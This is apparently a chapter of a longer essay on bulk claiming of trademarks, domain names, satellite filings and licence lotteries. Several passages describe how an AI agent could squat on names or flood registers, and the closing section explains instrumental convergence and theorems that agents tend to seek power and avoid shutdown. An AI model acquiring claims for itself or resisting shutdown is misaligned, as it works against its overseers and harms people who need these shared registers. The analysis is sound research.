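| Set of names | Identical to a registered US trademark | Confusingly similar to one | Registered under .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most common English words | 61.9% | All but nine | All but four, leaving out words of one or two letters |
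| 86,408 common English words | 23.5% | 97.1% | 89.5% |
| 151,671 US surnames | 14.6% | Not measured for the full list | 99.5% |

The words in the second row that exactly match a trademark make up 74% of everyday word use, and the matching surnames belong to 55% of Americans. Of the thousand most common words, 187 had no exact match, but these include words that few businesses would want as a brand, such as "disease", "killed" and "perhaps".

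The figures for similar names come from a formula that compares spelling. It counts "snapple" as similar to "apple" but doesn't count "epple", so it misses some names that a customer would confuse. On the other hand, the percentages in the table include trademarks for any kind of goods, and two companies can share a name if their customers won't mix them up. Delta is a trademark of both an airline and a maker of taps. A squatter who wants to control a word through trademarks therefore has to claim it for many kinds of goods, whereas only one person can hold delta.com.

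New businesses seem to be adapting. Invented words rose from 75% of single-word applications in 1985 to 83% in 2014, and the average trademark grew from 1.94 words to 2.26. Beebe and Fromer accept that marketing fashions could explain part of these changes.

When the USPTO objected that a name was too close to an existing trademark, applicants who already owned a related registration overcame the objection 79% of the time, compared with 37% for other applicants. A bulk filer's first few hundred trademarks could therefore make the next few hundred easier to get, if the early ones stay registered.

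The law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette praised the data in a reply to the article, but was cautious about the conclusion that running out of common words does much harm. According to The TTABlog's *Recommended Reading* (2018), she wanted more research on the actual harm, and on any benefits that offset it, before anyone changed the system. Millions of separate applicants used up these words without anyone hoarding them on purpose. Most were presumably businesses that wanted a name for something they sold.

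### Faked proof of use

The use requirement works only if examiners can recognise a false specimen. *Fraudulent Trademarks*, Senate testimony by Beebe and Fromer (2019), describes a random sample of 365 US applications from China in 2017 that covered only clothing and claimed the mark was already in use. Beebe and Fromer judged that 244 of them (66.9%) were probably fraudulent. The USPTO had refused only 49 of the 365 because of altered images, and 38.9% of the suspect applications became registered trademarks.

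Some of the fakes were crude. One applicant's price tag was in yuan, and another had hung its own tag on a garment with the Chanel trademark repeated along the sleeves. But the 66.9% also includes applications that looked suspicious only because the name was an unpronounceable string such as KXCFCYS. Such names appeared in 44% of the sample, and visible signs of digital editing in 26%. A strange name isn't proof of fraud, because a real clothing seller might choose one to get through examination quickly. Online marketplaces reserve some seller tools for trademark owners, and a meaningless string is unlikely to resemble an existing mark.

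Image generators can now produce a convincing photograph of a labelled shirt without the rough edges that showed many of these specimens were fake. Examiners will probably have to rely more on other evidence, such as whether anyone can buy the shirt.

Some foreign applicants can register a mark in the United States without first submitting a specimen. If they already have a registration abroad, or apply through the international trademark treaty, they need only declare a genuine intention to use the mark, and they usually don't have to prove use for another five or six years. These routes accounted for about 21,000 of the 385,249 applications to the main US register in 2016. A squatter can use them to protect an unused name for several years, but can't sue for infringement without using the mark.

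### Why the applications came

Chinese applicants filed 42 US trademark applications in 1985 and 51,312 in 2017. Many of these applicants were ordinary exporters, but local governments in China were also paying people to register trademarks. China IP Law Update's *USPTO Releases Report on Distortions Caused by Chinese Monetary Incentives* (2021) relays the US Patent and Trademark Office's finding that China reportedly had more than 70 local trademark subsidy schemes, which often paid more than registration cost.

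Fortune (2021) cites an earlier report that Shenzhen paid about $800 for each registered US trademark. Josh Gerben, a trademark lawyer, told the magazine that a person in China could make a living wage from such payments by registering a couple of trademarks a month.

The filing condition p × v > d + f + u explains the incentive. In 2017 the cheapest US trademark application cost $225. If a fake application had a 38.9% chance of registration and Shenzhen paid $800 for each registration, the expected payment was $311, so an applicant could expect to make about $86 per application before paying the filing agent. Bulk filers usually have to find names that somebody else wants, but these applicants didn't, because the subsidy was paid even if the trademark was worthless.

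### How the United States removes bad trademarks

Congress responded with the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, whose new procedures opened in December 2021. Anyone can ask the USPTO to remove goods or services from a registration because the owner never used the mark for them. This procedure, called expungement, is available from three to ten years after registration. A second procedure, reexamination, is available for the first five years and applies when the mark was not in use by the date the owner had sworn to. The challenger pays $400 per class and submits evidence of a reasonable search for use of the mark. If the office agrees there is a case, the owner has to prove use. The office can also start either procedure itself.

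These procedures are cheap compared with a patent review, but they deal with one registration at a time. For very large numbers of filings, the USPTO has instead sanctioned the company that submitted them. In 2021 it terminated more than 15,000 applications handled by Huanyee, a Shenzhen trademark agency. Wininger (2021), in *USPTO Sanctions Chinese Trademark Agency by Terminating Over 15,000 U.S. Trademark Applications*, notes that Huanyee had publicised local subsidies of up to 3,000 yuan (about $464) per trademark.

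The largest order came on 6 August 2025, when the USPTO ended more than 52,000 applications and registrations connected to Seller Growth, a filing firm also based in Shenzhen. Foreign applicants must have a US-licensed lawyer, and the firm had got round this rule by using lawyers' names and faking their electronic signatures.

An earlier notice in the same case gave a smaller total of 41,741 trademarks, with application dates from 2010 to 2023, according to China IP Law Update's *USPTO Show Cause Order to Cancel More Than 40,000 China-Originated Trademark Registrations* (2025). That notice proposed to reopen decisions to register trademarks, while the August total also included applications, which probably explains most of the difference. The 50,000 figure in Newsworthy's article *USPTO Cancels Over 50,000 Fraudulent Trademark Registrations in Major Enforcement Effort* (2025) is not comparable.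 Despite the title, it counts goods and services that the office struck off under the 2020 Act, and one registration can list dozens of them.

Seller Growth made the 52,000 filings for clients, so the number doesn't show that one owner hoarded that many names. Buchanan's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations* reports false specimens in at least 2,500 applications, about 5% of the total, which doesn't show that most of the marks were fake. The USPTO terminated the rest because it could no longer trust anything the firm had submitted. Some clients were probably real businesses that had picked a bad agent, and a public advice centre in Shenzhen told them they could apply again through a qualified one.

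Still, the case suggests a weakness in automated bulk filing. If an agent submits 52,000 applications through one account and over one lawyer's signature, the office can reject them all for the same reason. Removing the same filings through $400 petitions would have cost at least $20.8 million. But the office was slow. It first accused Seller Growth in September 2022, nearly three years before the final order, and some of the trademarks had by then obstructed other applicants for a decade.

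Sanctions haven't ended the business either. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026) reports that the USPTO has accused Shenzhen Huanyee, which has the same name as the agency it punished in 2021, of more than 19,000 improper submissions. USPTO's *Fighting fraud* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the office had issued 11 more orders in six months, against around 10,500 filings.

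The wave of filings has not slowed US trademark examination so far. Applicants filed for more than 824,000 classes of goods and services in fiscal year 2025, up 7.4% (USPTO, *Trademark quality improves as inventory falls below 350,000*). In the first half of the next year, filings rose another 7%, yet the wait for a first decision fell from 5.6 months to 4.45 (USPTO, *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing*, 2026). A trademark takes much less time to examine than a patent, so an office can recover more easily from a surge in applications.

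### China's rule against hoarding

China's trademark office received 7.8 million applications in 2019, just over half the world total, according to DWW's summary of a USPTO report. The first to file for a trademark in China usually gets the rights to it, so squatters have more to gain there than in the United States.

China's revised Trademark Law, adopted in June 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Japanese law firm Sonoda & Kobayashi (2026) explains that the trademark office must reject applications filed without intent to use that clearly exceed the normal needs of a business. This rule replaces a "bad faith" test, which depends on what the applicant was thinking. The number of applications will become evidence, so a two-person company that applies for 4,000 names could have its applications rejected even if each name looks harmless. Malicious applications that cause harm can also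 lead to fines of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

The office will also be able to cancel trademarks that have gone unused for three years without waiting for a complaint. It won't be required to, and Sonoda & Kobayashi do not expect large-scale cancellation campaigns. Another change could help squatters by cutting the time outsiders have to oppose a new trademark from three months to two. That leaves a small foreign company less time to notice that somebody in China has applied to register its name.

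### When domain names came with a free trial

Nobody examines ordinary domain names before they are registered. Each ending, such as .com or .shop, has a registry that keeps the master list of names. The first person to order an unclaimed name through a registrar gets it. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, issues the contracts for endings that don't belong to a country.

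ICANN's rules let registrars return a new domain name within five days for a full refund, which was useful when a customer had misspelled something. In the mid-2000s speculators began using the refund to test names for free, a practice called domain tasting. They registered huge numbers of names, put advertisements on the pages and counted the visitors. At about $7 a year, a name had to earn roughly ten cents in five days to be worth keeping, and speculators returned nearly all the names that earned less. Some re-registered the same names every five days so that they never paid for them.

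By ICANN's count, registrars returned more than 15 million names in the peak month. In 2008 ICANN began charging 20 cents for each return above an allowance of 10% of a registrar's new names, and returns fell to about 2 million a month. In April 2009 it raised the charge to the full price of the name, and monthly returns fell below 60,000.

A fee of only 20 cents per returned name worked because tasters kept so few names. If one name in 200 was worth keeping, the fees on the other 199 added about $40 to its cost. The same fee would add little to the costs of a squatter that already knows which names are valuable and keeps most of what it buys.

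### Bulk registration today

The refund still exists, but the largest bulk buyers no longer seem to need it. The consultancy Interisle (2026) studied the 85 million domain names registered in 2025 under generic endings, which don't belong to a country. By May 2026, security companies had put 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists, which browsers and email services use to block scams and malware. Registrars' returns were far below the level that triggers ICANN's charge, so Interisle infers that criminals mostly pay for their names instead of returning them for a refund.

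In June 2026 Interisle sent the report to ICANN's board with a letter in which it gave a higher estimate, that bad actors may have registered close to 16.8 million names in 2025, a fifth of the total. This figure is a projection, and nobody has flagged that many names. Interisle first assumed that blocklists would grow to 10.1 million names by the end of 2026, because some criminals wait months before using a name. It then added two thirds, because ICANN researchers had found about two unlisted names for every three blocklisted ones in the same batches.

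Interisle's evidence suggests that the second step gives a slightly high estimate. When Interisle searched three domain endings for unlisted names that belonged with listed ones, it found 38%, 41% and 63% more names. Applied to 10.1 million, those rates give between 13.9 and 16.5 million names, or 16% to 19% of the year's registrations. But the ICANN researchers left out very large batches, so the true number could be higher. The report's sponsors include Meta and several security organisations, which have an interest in stricter rules for registrars, but Interisle says they did not influence the findings.

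About 88% of the blocklisted names were registered in bulk, which Interisle defines as ten or more names registered through one registrar, each no more than ten minutes after the last. The largest batch had 10,848 names and took five hours and 19 minutes to register, or about 34 names a minute, although Interisle gives the rate as 106.

A single operation can be much bigger than this. FUNNULL, a company that provides web infrastructure for investment scams, appears to have registered at least 100,000 names under .loan, many of them numbers such as 27272.loan. In January 2024, .loan had only 7,000 names in total. After the US government imposed sanctions on FUNNULL in May 2025, the company registered thousands more, some through American registrars.

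Another registrant bought at least 350,000 names under .bond in ten months, including cremation-services-37263.bond. Interisle's report describes this as an advertising network that other people used to spread malware, but in a shorter article Greg Aaron, who co-wrote the report, calls the same registrations a malware operation.

These operations show how many names one buyer can acquire, but they have little to do with enclosure, because nobody else wanted names like 27272.loan. Fraudsters treat names as disposable, and only one .bond name in 200 was renewed in 2025, whereas squatters keep paying for names that other people might want. Blocklists don't measure squatting, because an empty page with a "for sale" sign harms no visitor. Beebe and Fromer also couldn't tell from their data how many .com names belonged to squatters.

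Price probably affects both groups. Interisle cites research in which each one-dollar reduction in the price of a name was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. In late 2025, one Japanese registrar sold .bond names for about 75 cents each and registered more than a million of them in two months. At that price, holding 100,000 names for a year would cost about $75,000.

### Getting a name back

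A trademark owner can challenge a squatter under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which every buyer of a name under a generic ending accepts as part of the contract. The owner files a complaint with an approved body such as WIPO, and one or three independent panellists decide the case on written arguments. The owner must prove three things:

- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
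- The holder has no right or legitimate interest in the name.
- The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

If the trademark owner wins, the panel can order the registrar to transfer or cancel the name. It can't award money, so the squatter loses only the registration fee. US courts can award up to $100,000 per name for cybersquatting, but a lawsuit costs far more than a complaint.

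Suppose a squatter holds one name that resembles a company's trademark and asks $1,000 for it. A complaint costs about $1,500 plus legal fees, so paying is cheaper. If the squatter holds five such names and wants $1,000 for each, a single complaint can cover them all, and the company will probably fight. The squatter therefore does better by targeting 10,000 companies with one name each than by targeting one company with many. An AI agent could target that many companies fairly easily, since it could research each one and write to it separately.

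UDRP panels also rarely find bad faith if the holder registered the name before the complainant had any trademark rights, unless the holder was clearly anticipating those rights. An agent that bought thousands of attractive names that no business yet used would therefore usually be safe from a UDRP complaint.

Panels are more skeptical of holders who claim a coincidence. In one 2025 case that WIPO describes, the holder said the disputed name combined dictionary words from Greek, Turkish and English and belonged to a portfolio of "brandable" names. The panel wanted evidence that the whole name meant something apart from the complainant's trademark. This could cause trouble for an AI agent's portfolio, because a language model can find an innocent-sounding origin for almost any string of letters, but that explanation alone may not satisfy a panel.

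WIPO handled more than 6,200 domain name cases in 2025, its highest number ever, but squatting may not have reached a record. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* counted decisions by all five UDRP providers and found a very slight fall. WIPO includes disputes over country-code domains with their own rules, and counts cases when filed, while GigaLaw counts them when decided. The number of domain names in the decisions GigaLaw counted fell from 16,909 in 2024 to 13,739 in 2025. GigaLaw thinks this was partly because 2024 had some unusually large cases, and partly because it has become harder to find out who holds a name.

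A complaint can normally cover several names only if the same person controls them. Privacy services and European data protection rules now hide most holders' identities, so trademark owners have to rely on patterns in the registrations to show common control. In early 2026, this approach succeeded for the financial company Empower with 537 names and for L'Oréal with 705, according to CircleID's *UDRP Domain Disputes Surge on Back of Mega-Cases*. Filing a separate complaint for each name would have cost Empower about $800,000 in fees alone.

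The number of disputed names that quarter was 41% higher than a year earlier, but it would have been only about 4% higher without those two cases. L'Oréal asked the panel to cancel the 705 names in its case instead of transferring them, which means the same squatter could eventually buy them again.

For every domain name in a UDRP decision in 2025, security companies blocklisted about 600 names registered that year. Many of those are outside the procedure because a name such as 27272.loan doesn't resemble anyone's trademark, but the comparison gives an idea of how few names a system of individual complaints can deal with.

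### Registrars open to AI agents

Registrars have sent orders to registries automatically for more than twenty years, and many let customers automate their own orders through an API, an interface that accepts instructions from software. Since 2025 some registrars have adapted these interfaces for AI agents. *The State of Agentic Domain Management, 2026* (Bian, 2026) reports that Name.com advertised an "AI-native" platform in July 2025 and now lets agents buy and manage names. On 15 April 2026 Cloudflare began a public test of its own version, which lets agents search for names, compare prices and register them. Namefi accepts payment in a digital currency from agents without a customer account.

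Bian writes for Namefi, so she has a reason to promote the idea, but she acknowledges that none of the three companies had documented a spending limit that the registrar enforces. An owner who wants to stop an agent from buying 5,000 names has to set the limit in the agent's software or on its payment method.

Bian found no registrar or registry that publishes how many domain names AI agents register, so it is hard to say whether any agent has bought names in bulk, let alone without being told to. The huge batches in Interisle's report are not evidence that agents have done this, because a few lines of ordinary code can produce every number from 00001 to 99999, and FUNNULL's sequences look like the work of such a program.

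Easier access for software may still increase abuse. Research that Interisle cites linked registrar APIs to a 401% rise in malicious registrations, though this is a correlation, and bulk buyers may choose registrars that have an API. An AI agent adds judgement about which names to buy. It could read company announcements, guess what a new product will be called, register the name and negotiate the sale. In the earlier example, a squatter with a 2% chance of selling each $15 name for $1,000 made $5 per name on average. If an agent raised the chance to 4%, the average profit would be $25 per name.

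### What a squatter can charge

A squatter can't charge more than the buyer would lose by choosing another name. Suppose a new company thinks millrise.com would be worth $5,000 to it. The same name under .ai would be worth $4,200 and cost $80 to register, for a net gain of $4,120. The company should then pay at most $880 for the .com name. If the best alternative were worth only $1,000, with the same $80 fee, the squatter could charge up to $4,080.

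New endings should lower this limit by giving buyers more alternatives. ICANN took applications for another round in 2026, and Interisle expects the first new endings to open in 2027. Some existing alternatives have become popular, including .ai, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla and grew from about 598,000 names at the start of 2025 to a million in January 2026. But .com still accounted for 46% of new generic names in 2025, which suggests that many buyers prefer it.

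A company that already owns a famous name gains little from a new domain ending, which gives squatters another place to register that name. The 537 names in Empower's complaint, for example, were part of a phishing scheme against Empower's customers.

Invented words are harder to use up. At the usual wholesale price of $10.26 a year each, holding all of the roughly 11.9 million possible five-letter .com names would cost $122 million a year, and holding all the six-letter names would cost $3.2 billion. Most of these strings are unpronounceable, but a squatter doesn't know which of the pronounceable ones somebody will want.

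Good invented words are scarcer than these numbers suggest, but many probably remain. Beebe and Fromer found that 52% of the 10,753 most common English syllables were already trademarks, and that the unclaimed ones included "gloud" and "gehnst". But two syllables can combine in more than 115 million ways, so even if only one in a hundred made a decent brand, there would be over a million to choose from. Applications for single invented words were about half as likely as those for common words and surnames to fail because of an earlier trademark.

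A squatter gains most by waiting until a company reveals the name it has chosen. US trademark applications become public within days, and an agent that monitored them could buy the matching domain names almost at once. A company can prevent this for about $15 by registering the domain name before it files for the trademark.

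## Radio spectrum and satellite orbits

Someone who registers a domain name can keep it as long as they pay the yearly fee, but the ITU cancels a satellite operator's claim if the operator puts nothing in orbit within seven years. Until then, a government can hold a claim for 100,000 satellites without anyone building one.

### Why satellites need a register

Interference is hardest to avoid in geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 km above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above one spot and a dish on the ground can point at it without moving. But the dish also picks up signals from neighboring satellites. If satellites on the same frequencies have to be two degrees apart, the ring has room for 180 of them, and an operator can't reach the customers it wants from many of those positions.

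Satellites a few hundred kilometres up cross the sky in minutes, so a network needs many of them to give continuous service. Two such networks interfere when their satellites line up as seen from an antenna on the ground. Operators can switch frequencies or satellites at those moments, but only if they know each other's plans. The ITU's register covers frequencies, but nobody assigns altitudes, so operators have to avoid collisions by other means.

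Filing first helps only in the bands where governments queue for orbital positions and frequencies. *The ITU Radio Regulations and WRC-15 Challenges Related to Space Services* (2013) explains that the other bands have plans that give each country its own orbital position and frequencies, which it can start using at any time. These plans cover a considerable part of the spectrum for space communication.

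### From request to launch

For most large communications networks, a government first sends the Bureau a request for coordination, which sets the priority date and lists the orbits, frequencies and other technical details. Under ITU's *Procedure for effecting coordination with or obtaining agreement of other administrations*, the Bureau identifies which governments the network might affect and publishes the details, normally within four months. The governments negotiate, and the later applicant usually has to accommodate the earlier one. Systems exempt from coordination need only an advance notice, which a government can send up to seven years before the planned start. If a government doesn't pay the ITU's fee, the Bureau cancels the publication and everyone else can ignore the filing.

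The government later notifies the frequencies for recording, and the operator has to bring them into use. For a low-orbit communications network, ITU's *Bringing into use and suspension of space services frequency assignments* (2020) requires only that one working satellite stay in one of the planned orbital planes for 90 days. A single satellite therefore meets the first deadline whether the planned network has ten satellites or 96,714.

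Until 2019, a single satellite could secure the claim for a whole network. That year, a world conference of ITU members added deployment milestones for large networks in certain bands.

| Years since the Bureau received the request | What must be in orbit |
|---|---|
| 7 | One satellite, at the start of its 90 days |
| 9 | 10% of the network |
| 12 | 50% |
| 14 | 100% |

Press accounts disagree about the deadlines. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* counts two, five and seven years from the filing, which would halve the total time available. Under the ITU's text, those periods start seven years after the filing, so the deadlines are years 9, 12 and 14, as Forrester (2026) reports in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*.

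A government that misses a milestone has to cut its filing to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, and the actual number at the third. If a planned network of 96,714 satellites has 100 in orbit at the first milestone, after nine years, the filing shrinks to 1,000, and the operator keeps its original priority date for those. An operator that isn't sure how many satellites it will want therefore has good reason to ask for too many.

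Some other rules target claims that aren't backed by a satellite. A government must name the satellite's manufacturer and launch company by the seven-year deadline. In geostationary orbit, an operator could once secure several positions by moving one satellite between them. Governments must now disclose whether the satellite was used to secure another position in the previous three years, though the rule doesn't forbid reusing it this way. A government can also suspend a network for up to three years without losing the network's protection.

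### Paper satellites

People in the industry call a satellite that exists only in a filing a "paper satellite". The best-known early case is Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people. Around 1990 it had no satellites but filed for 16 geostationary positions, some of the last good ones between Asia and America. Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that handled much of the world's satellite traffic, objected that Tonga was speculating. Tonga gave up all but about six of the positions and earned money by renting those to foreign operators through a company called Tongasat.

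As late as 1997, ITU gave governments six years to launch, plus a possible extension of three. The later, shorter limit didn't stop excessive filing. In a text prepared for its 2015 conference, ITU (2015) described governments that sent a fresh advance notice every 18 months, and others that requested positions every one to three degrees along parts of the geostationary ring, all in the same band. Twenty requests at three-degree intervals would cover a sixth of the ring. No rule required a government to withdraw a request early, even if it had dropped the project.

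Low-orbit networks made much larger claims possible, because one filing can cover any number of satellites. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a network of more than 300,000, called Cinnamon-937. Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, gives the number as 337,320, while *China in Space* gives 327,230; one of the figures may be a copying error. Rwanda has no rockets and had launched none of the satellites when Hill was writing. SpaceX had about 9,400 satellites in low orbit at the time. SpaceX has also filed through a small state, applying for 29,998 satellites through Tonga in 2023.

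In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites. Two networks called CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each, account for 95% of the total. Both belong to a new research institute whose partners include universities and state companies. According to Hill, China submitted these two requests one day before the institute was registered on 30 December. This was possible because the formal applicant at the ITU is always a government.

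By June 2026 Forrester was reporting a Chinese filing for 244,000 satellites. That figure is probably a combined total rather than a new filing. China in Space counted 50,730 satellites in earlier Chinese plans, and adding the institute's 193,428 gives 244,158.

If the ITU received the CTC requests on 29 December 2025, the first satellite in each of the two networks is due by the end of 2032, and about 19,300 satellites in total are due by the end of 2034. Meeting the second target would take around 2,150 satellites a year from 2026, close to the 2,300 that SpaceX launched in 2025. The final half of the two networks would have to be launched in two years, at about 48,000 satellites a year. China's two most advanced networks had only 116 and 108 satellites in orbit in October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *China wants 200,000 satellites* (2026). Launches have sped up since then.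 People's Daily's *China's satellite internet sector enters a phase of rapid expansion* (2026) describes a week in September 2026 in which six Chinese rockets carried more than 30 satellites. At 30 a week, launching both CTC networks would take over 120 years.

Commentators disagree about what China wants from the filings. SatNews' *Geopolitical Analysis* (2026) cites Monique Taylor, who calls them part of a strategy of "regulatory flooding". *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) similarly treats them as a state's use of a commercial loophole. China in Space reports two other explanations from within China, that the country wanted to secure frequencies before its competitors did and that it wanted to start an international argument about the first-come, first-served rule. China had recently complained at the United Nations about how much spectrum and orbital space SpaceX's Starlink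 network was taking up.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial radio use in the United States, for permission to run up to a million satellites as data centres in orbit. The FCC invited comments a few days later (FCC, 2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency approved the million satellites on 25 November. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space sustainability, had asked for a thorough review of interference, launches and re-entry. The American Astronomical Society said the decision would harm observatories, but the FCC considers effects on astronomy and the environment outside its powers.

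An FCC licence is a national permission, and the US government has to make any ITU filing for the network separately. The FCC's deadlines follow the same pattern as the ITU's, but start from the day of approval. SpaceX needs 100,000 of these satellites in orbit by November 2035, which means launching about 11,000 a year, nearly five times its 2025 rate. It would then have to launch 400,000 in the next three years and 500,000 in the two after that.

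| Network | Satellites | Filed | First satellite due | 10% due | All due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 327,230 or 337,320 | 2021 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| SpaceX, through Tonga | 29,998 | 2023 | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |
| China, CTC-1 and CTC-2 | 193,428 | December 2025 | December 2032 | December 2034 | December 2039 |
| SpaceX, orbital data centres (FCC licence) | Up to 1,000,000 | January 2026 | November 2033 | November 2035 | November 2040 |

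The first three rows follow the ITU's general timetable. As of December 2026, none of the four networks had reached its first deadline, so it is too early to tell which of them are paper networks.

### What a filing is worth before launch

According to Forrester, later applicants for the same frequencies have to coordinate with the first, even if the first has done nothing beyond applying. They can change their design, ask the government that applied first for an agreement, or go ahead and hope that the earlier network is never built.

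Suppose a company wants to launch 300 satellites on frequencies that an earlier filing covers. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the earlier network will be built, which would force the company to make changes costing $200 million. It would therefore pay up to the expected cost of $10 million for an agreement that removed the risk. The earlier filing may have cost tens of thousands of Swiss francs, and part of its value, like that of a doubtful patent, comes from other people's uncertainty.

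A single launch in the seventh year gives competitors little evidence of whether a network is realistic, and Hill notes that finding out could take a decade. In the worst case, an applicant could keep spectrum out of use for 14 years.

However, a satellite that exists only in a filing can neither cause nor suffer interference. ITU rules let a newcomer record its frequencies without every agreement in place, as long as it stops any harmful interference to the networks ahead of it. A company with its own money and rockets can therefore start serving customers before the earlier claimant has launched anything. A company that has to borrow will find this harder, because lenders will ask what happens if the earlier network is launched. Paper filings therefore probably hurt small operators more than SpaceX, much as patents seem to block small companies most.

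### Proposals for the 2027 conference

ITU members will next revise the rules at the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-27), which China is hosting. The main US proposals concern how satellites share frequencies. Neenan (2026), in *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC*, reports that the American delegation will try to extend the FCC's satellite sharing rules to other countries. Kane and Scherer (2026), in *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, want the United States to support more flexible sharing, more spectrum for satellites, and services that connect satellites directly to phones. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argues that the limits on transmissions from low-orbit satellites are outdated and too strict. Looser limits would let each network carry more traffic, but they wouldn't shorten the seven years operators have to start using the frequencies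 they file for, or make it riskier to ask for too many satellites.

Changes to the queue would come under each conference's standing agenda item on satellite filing procedures. Another WRC-27 item deals with equitable access to some of the higher satellite frequencies, which matters to countries that expect to launch late. Hill raises the possibility of market-based filing fees. A charge for each satellite would greatly change the incentives. At 100 francs per satellite, the two CTC filings would cost over 19 million francs, while a filing for 300 satellites would cost 30,000.

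China's position could be awkward for reformers. It has complained about what the current rules gave SpaceX, but it has also just made its largest set of claims ever under those rules.

### The American licence lotteries

The ITU deals only with governments, so it has never had to handle applications from the general public, but the FCC has. When mobile phones arrived in the early 1980s, the FCC divided the United States into 734 local markets and planned two cellular licences for each. For the 30 largest cities, it compared the applicants' plans at hearings, as it had long done for radio and television stations. The hearings were slow and expensive, and the plans were often hard to tell apart. In 1984 the FCC decided to award the remaining licences by lottery when several applicants wanted the same one.

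A winner could sell the licence, so people with no interest in running a phone company entered too. Applicants had to submit an engineering plan, which should have kept most of them out, but firms that became known as application mills drew up one plan for a market and sold copies, with the other paperwork, to hundreds of customers. Each applicant could enter only once per market, but the mills could sign up as many applicants as they could find. The FCC eventually received almost 400,000 cellular applications, an average of more than 500 per market.

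Some winners became rich. In 1989 a partnership won the licence for Cape Cod in Massachusetts and soon sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. The licence still reached a company that could build a network, but only after a delay, and most of its value went to people who had contributed only an entry.

The filing condition p × v > d + f + u predicts this kind of flood. With N entries in a fair lottery, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so people keep entering until N reaches the value of the licence divided by the cost of an entry. If a licence is worth $1 million and an entry costs $1,000, the lottery should attract about 1,000 entries. If the cost falls to $10, it should attract 100,000. Entrants spend $1 million in total in both cases, as much as the licence is worth, but the regulator has 100 times as many applications to process in the second.

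Economists had recommended selling licences to the highest bidder since at least 1959, when Ronald Coase made the case for it. Congress authorised auctions in August 1993. In the first, in July 1994, the FCC sold ten nationwide licences for paging and similar services for $617 million. The application mills had little to offer bidders, because filing more applications doesn't help anyone win an auction without the money to bid.

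### What AI would add

Every case described here involves governments, companies or private individuals, and none is known to involve an AI agent acting for itself. The application mills used photocopiers to do much of what people now worry language models will do. An AI agent could have made the copying harder to spot by writing a slightly different engineering plan for each customer. Any register that is open to the public and picks winners at random would be vulnerable to this today.

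AI makes less difference at the ITU, because the work of drafting never limited the size of claims there. Two Chinese filings were enough to cover 193,428 satellites. If each filing had cost 50,000 francs in fees, China would have paid about half a franc per satellite. Producing a thousand filings instead of two would mostly create more work for the Bureau and more bills for the government that sent them.

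The harder step is finding a government willing to file. A national regulator can refuse, and if it files, it has to deal with complaints from other countries. An agent could write to 190 governments at once and would need only one to accept. The examples of Tonga and Rwanda suggest that some small states would consider an offer, though a person or company would normally have to make it and sign the contract.

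After that, a holder with money could keep a large claim for years. It needs no hardware for the first seven. It could then launch one small satellite on somebody else's rocket, for perhaps a million dollars, and keep a claim to thousands more for another two years. The tenfold limit applies in year nine, when a holder with one satellite in orbit would be left with a claim to ten. To keep a claim to 100,000, it would need 10,000 satellites in orbit, which would take factories and rockets that automated filing cannot supply.

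AI could also help small ministries meet the four-month deadline for objections by comparing each published request with the country's own networks and drafting replies to the requests that matter.

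## Whether an AI agent would seek claims and could own them

The bulk filers described so far were people, companies or governments. An AI agent filing for itself would need a reason to want claims and a way to hold them.

### Why almost any goal might lead to resources

An agent built to calculate digits of pi and one built to cure a disease could both use more computers. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all AI systems with goals would protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental aim is one an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom claimed that a few such aims, including resource acquisition, help with so many final goals that they are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent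 agents."

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains that time, space, matter and energy could serve almost any goal by providing extra hardware, backups and protection. Legal claims are less directly useful than a resource like electricity, which runs a computer whoever controls it, because a patent is useful only if courts enforce it and companies pay for it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into theorems. They modelled the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action that leads to another state, possibly with some randomness, and a reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. They defined the power of a state s as:

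POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in the state itself.
- V\*(s) is the most reward, in total, that the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much.
- The average covers a whole range of reward functions, because power is meant to be useful for many goals.

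Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, its power is 1/2, because it gets whatever that state is worth. If the agent can choose between two permanent states, it takes the better one and its power is 2/3. With nine to choose from, its power is 0.9.

The central proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to either of two, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign these rewards, and in four of them the best state is on the right. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least half of the reassignments that make one side better than the other favour the larger side. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so agents that maximise their long-run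 average reward tend to avoid it.

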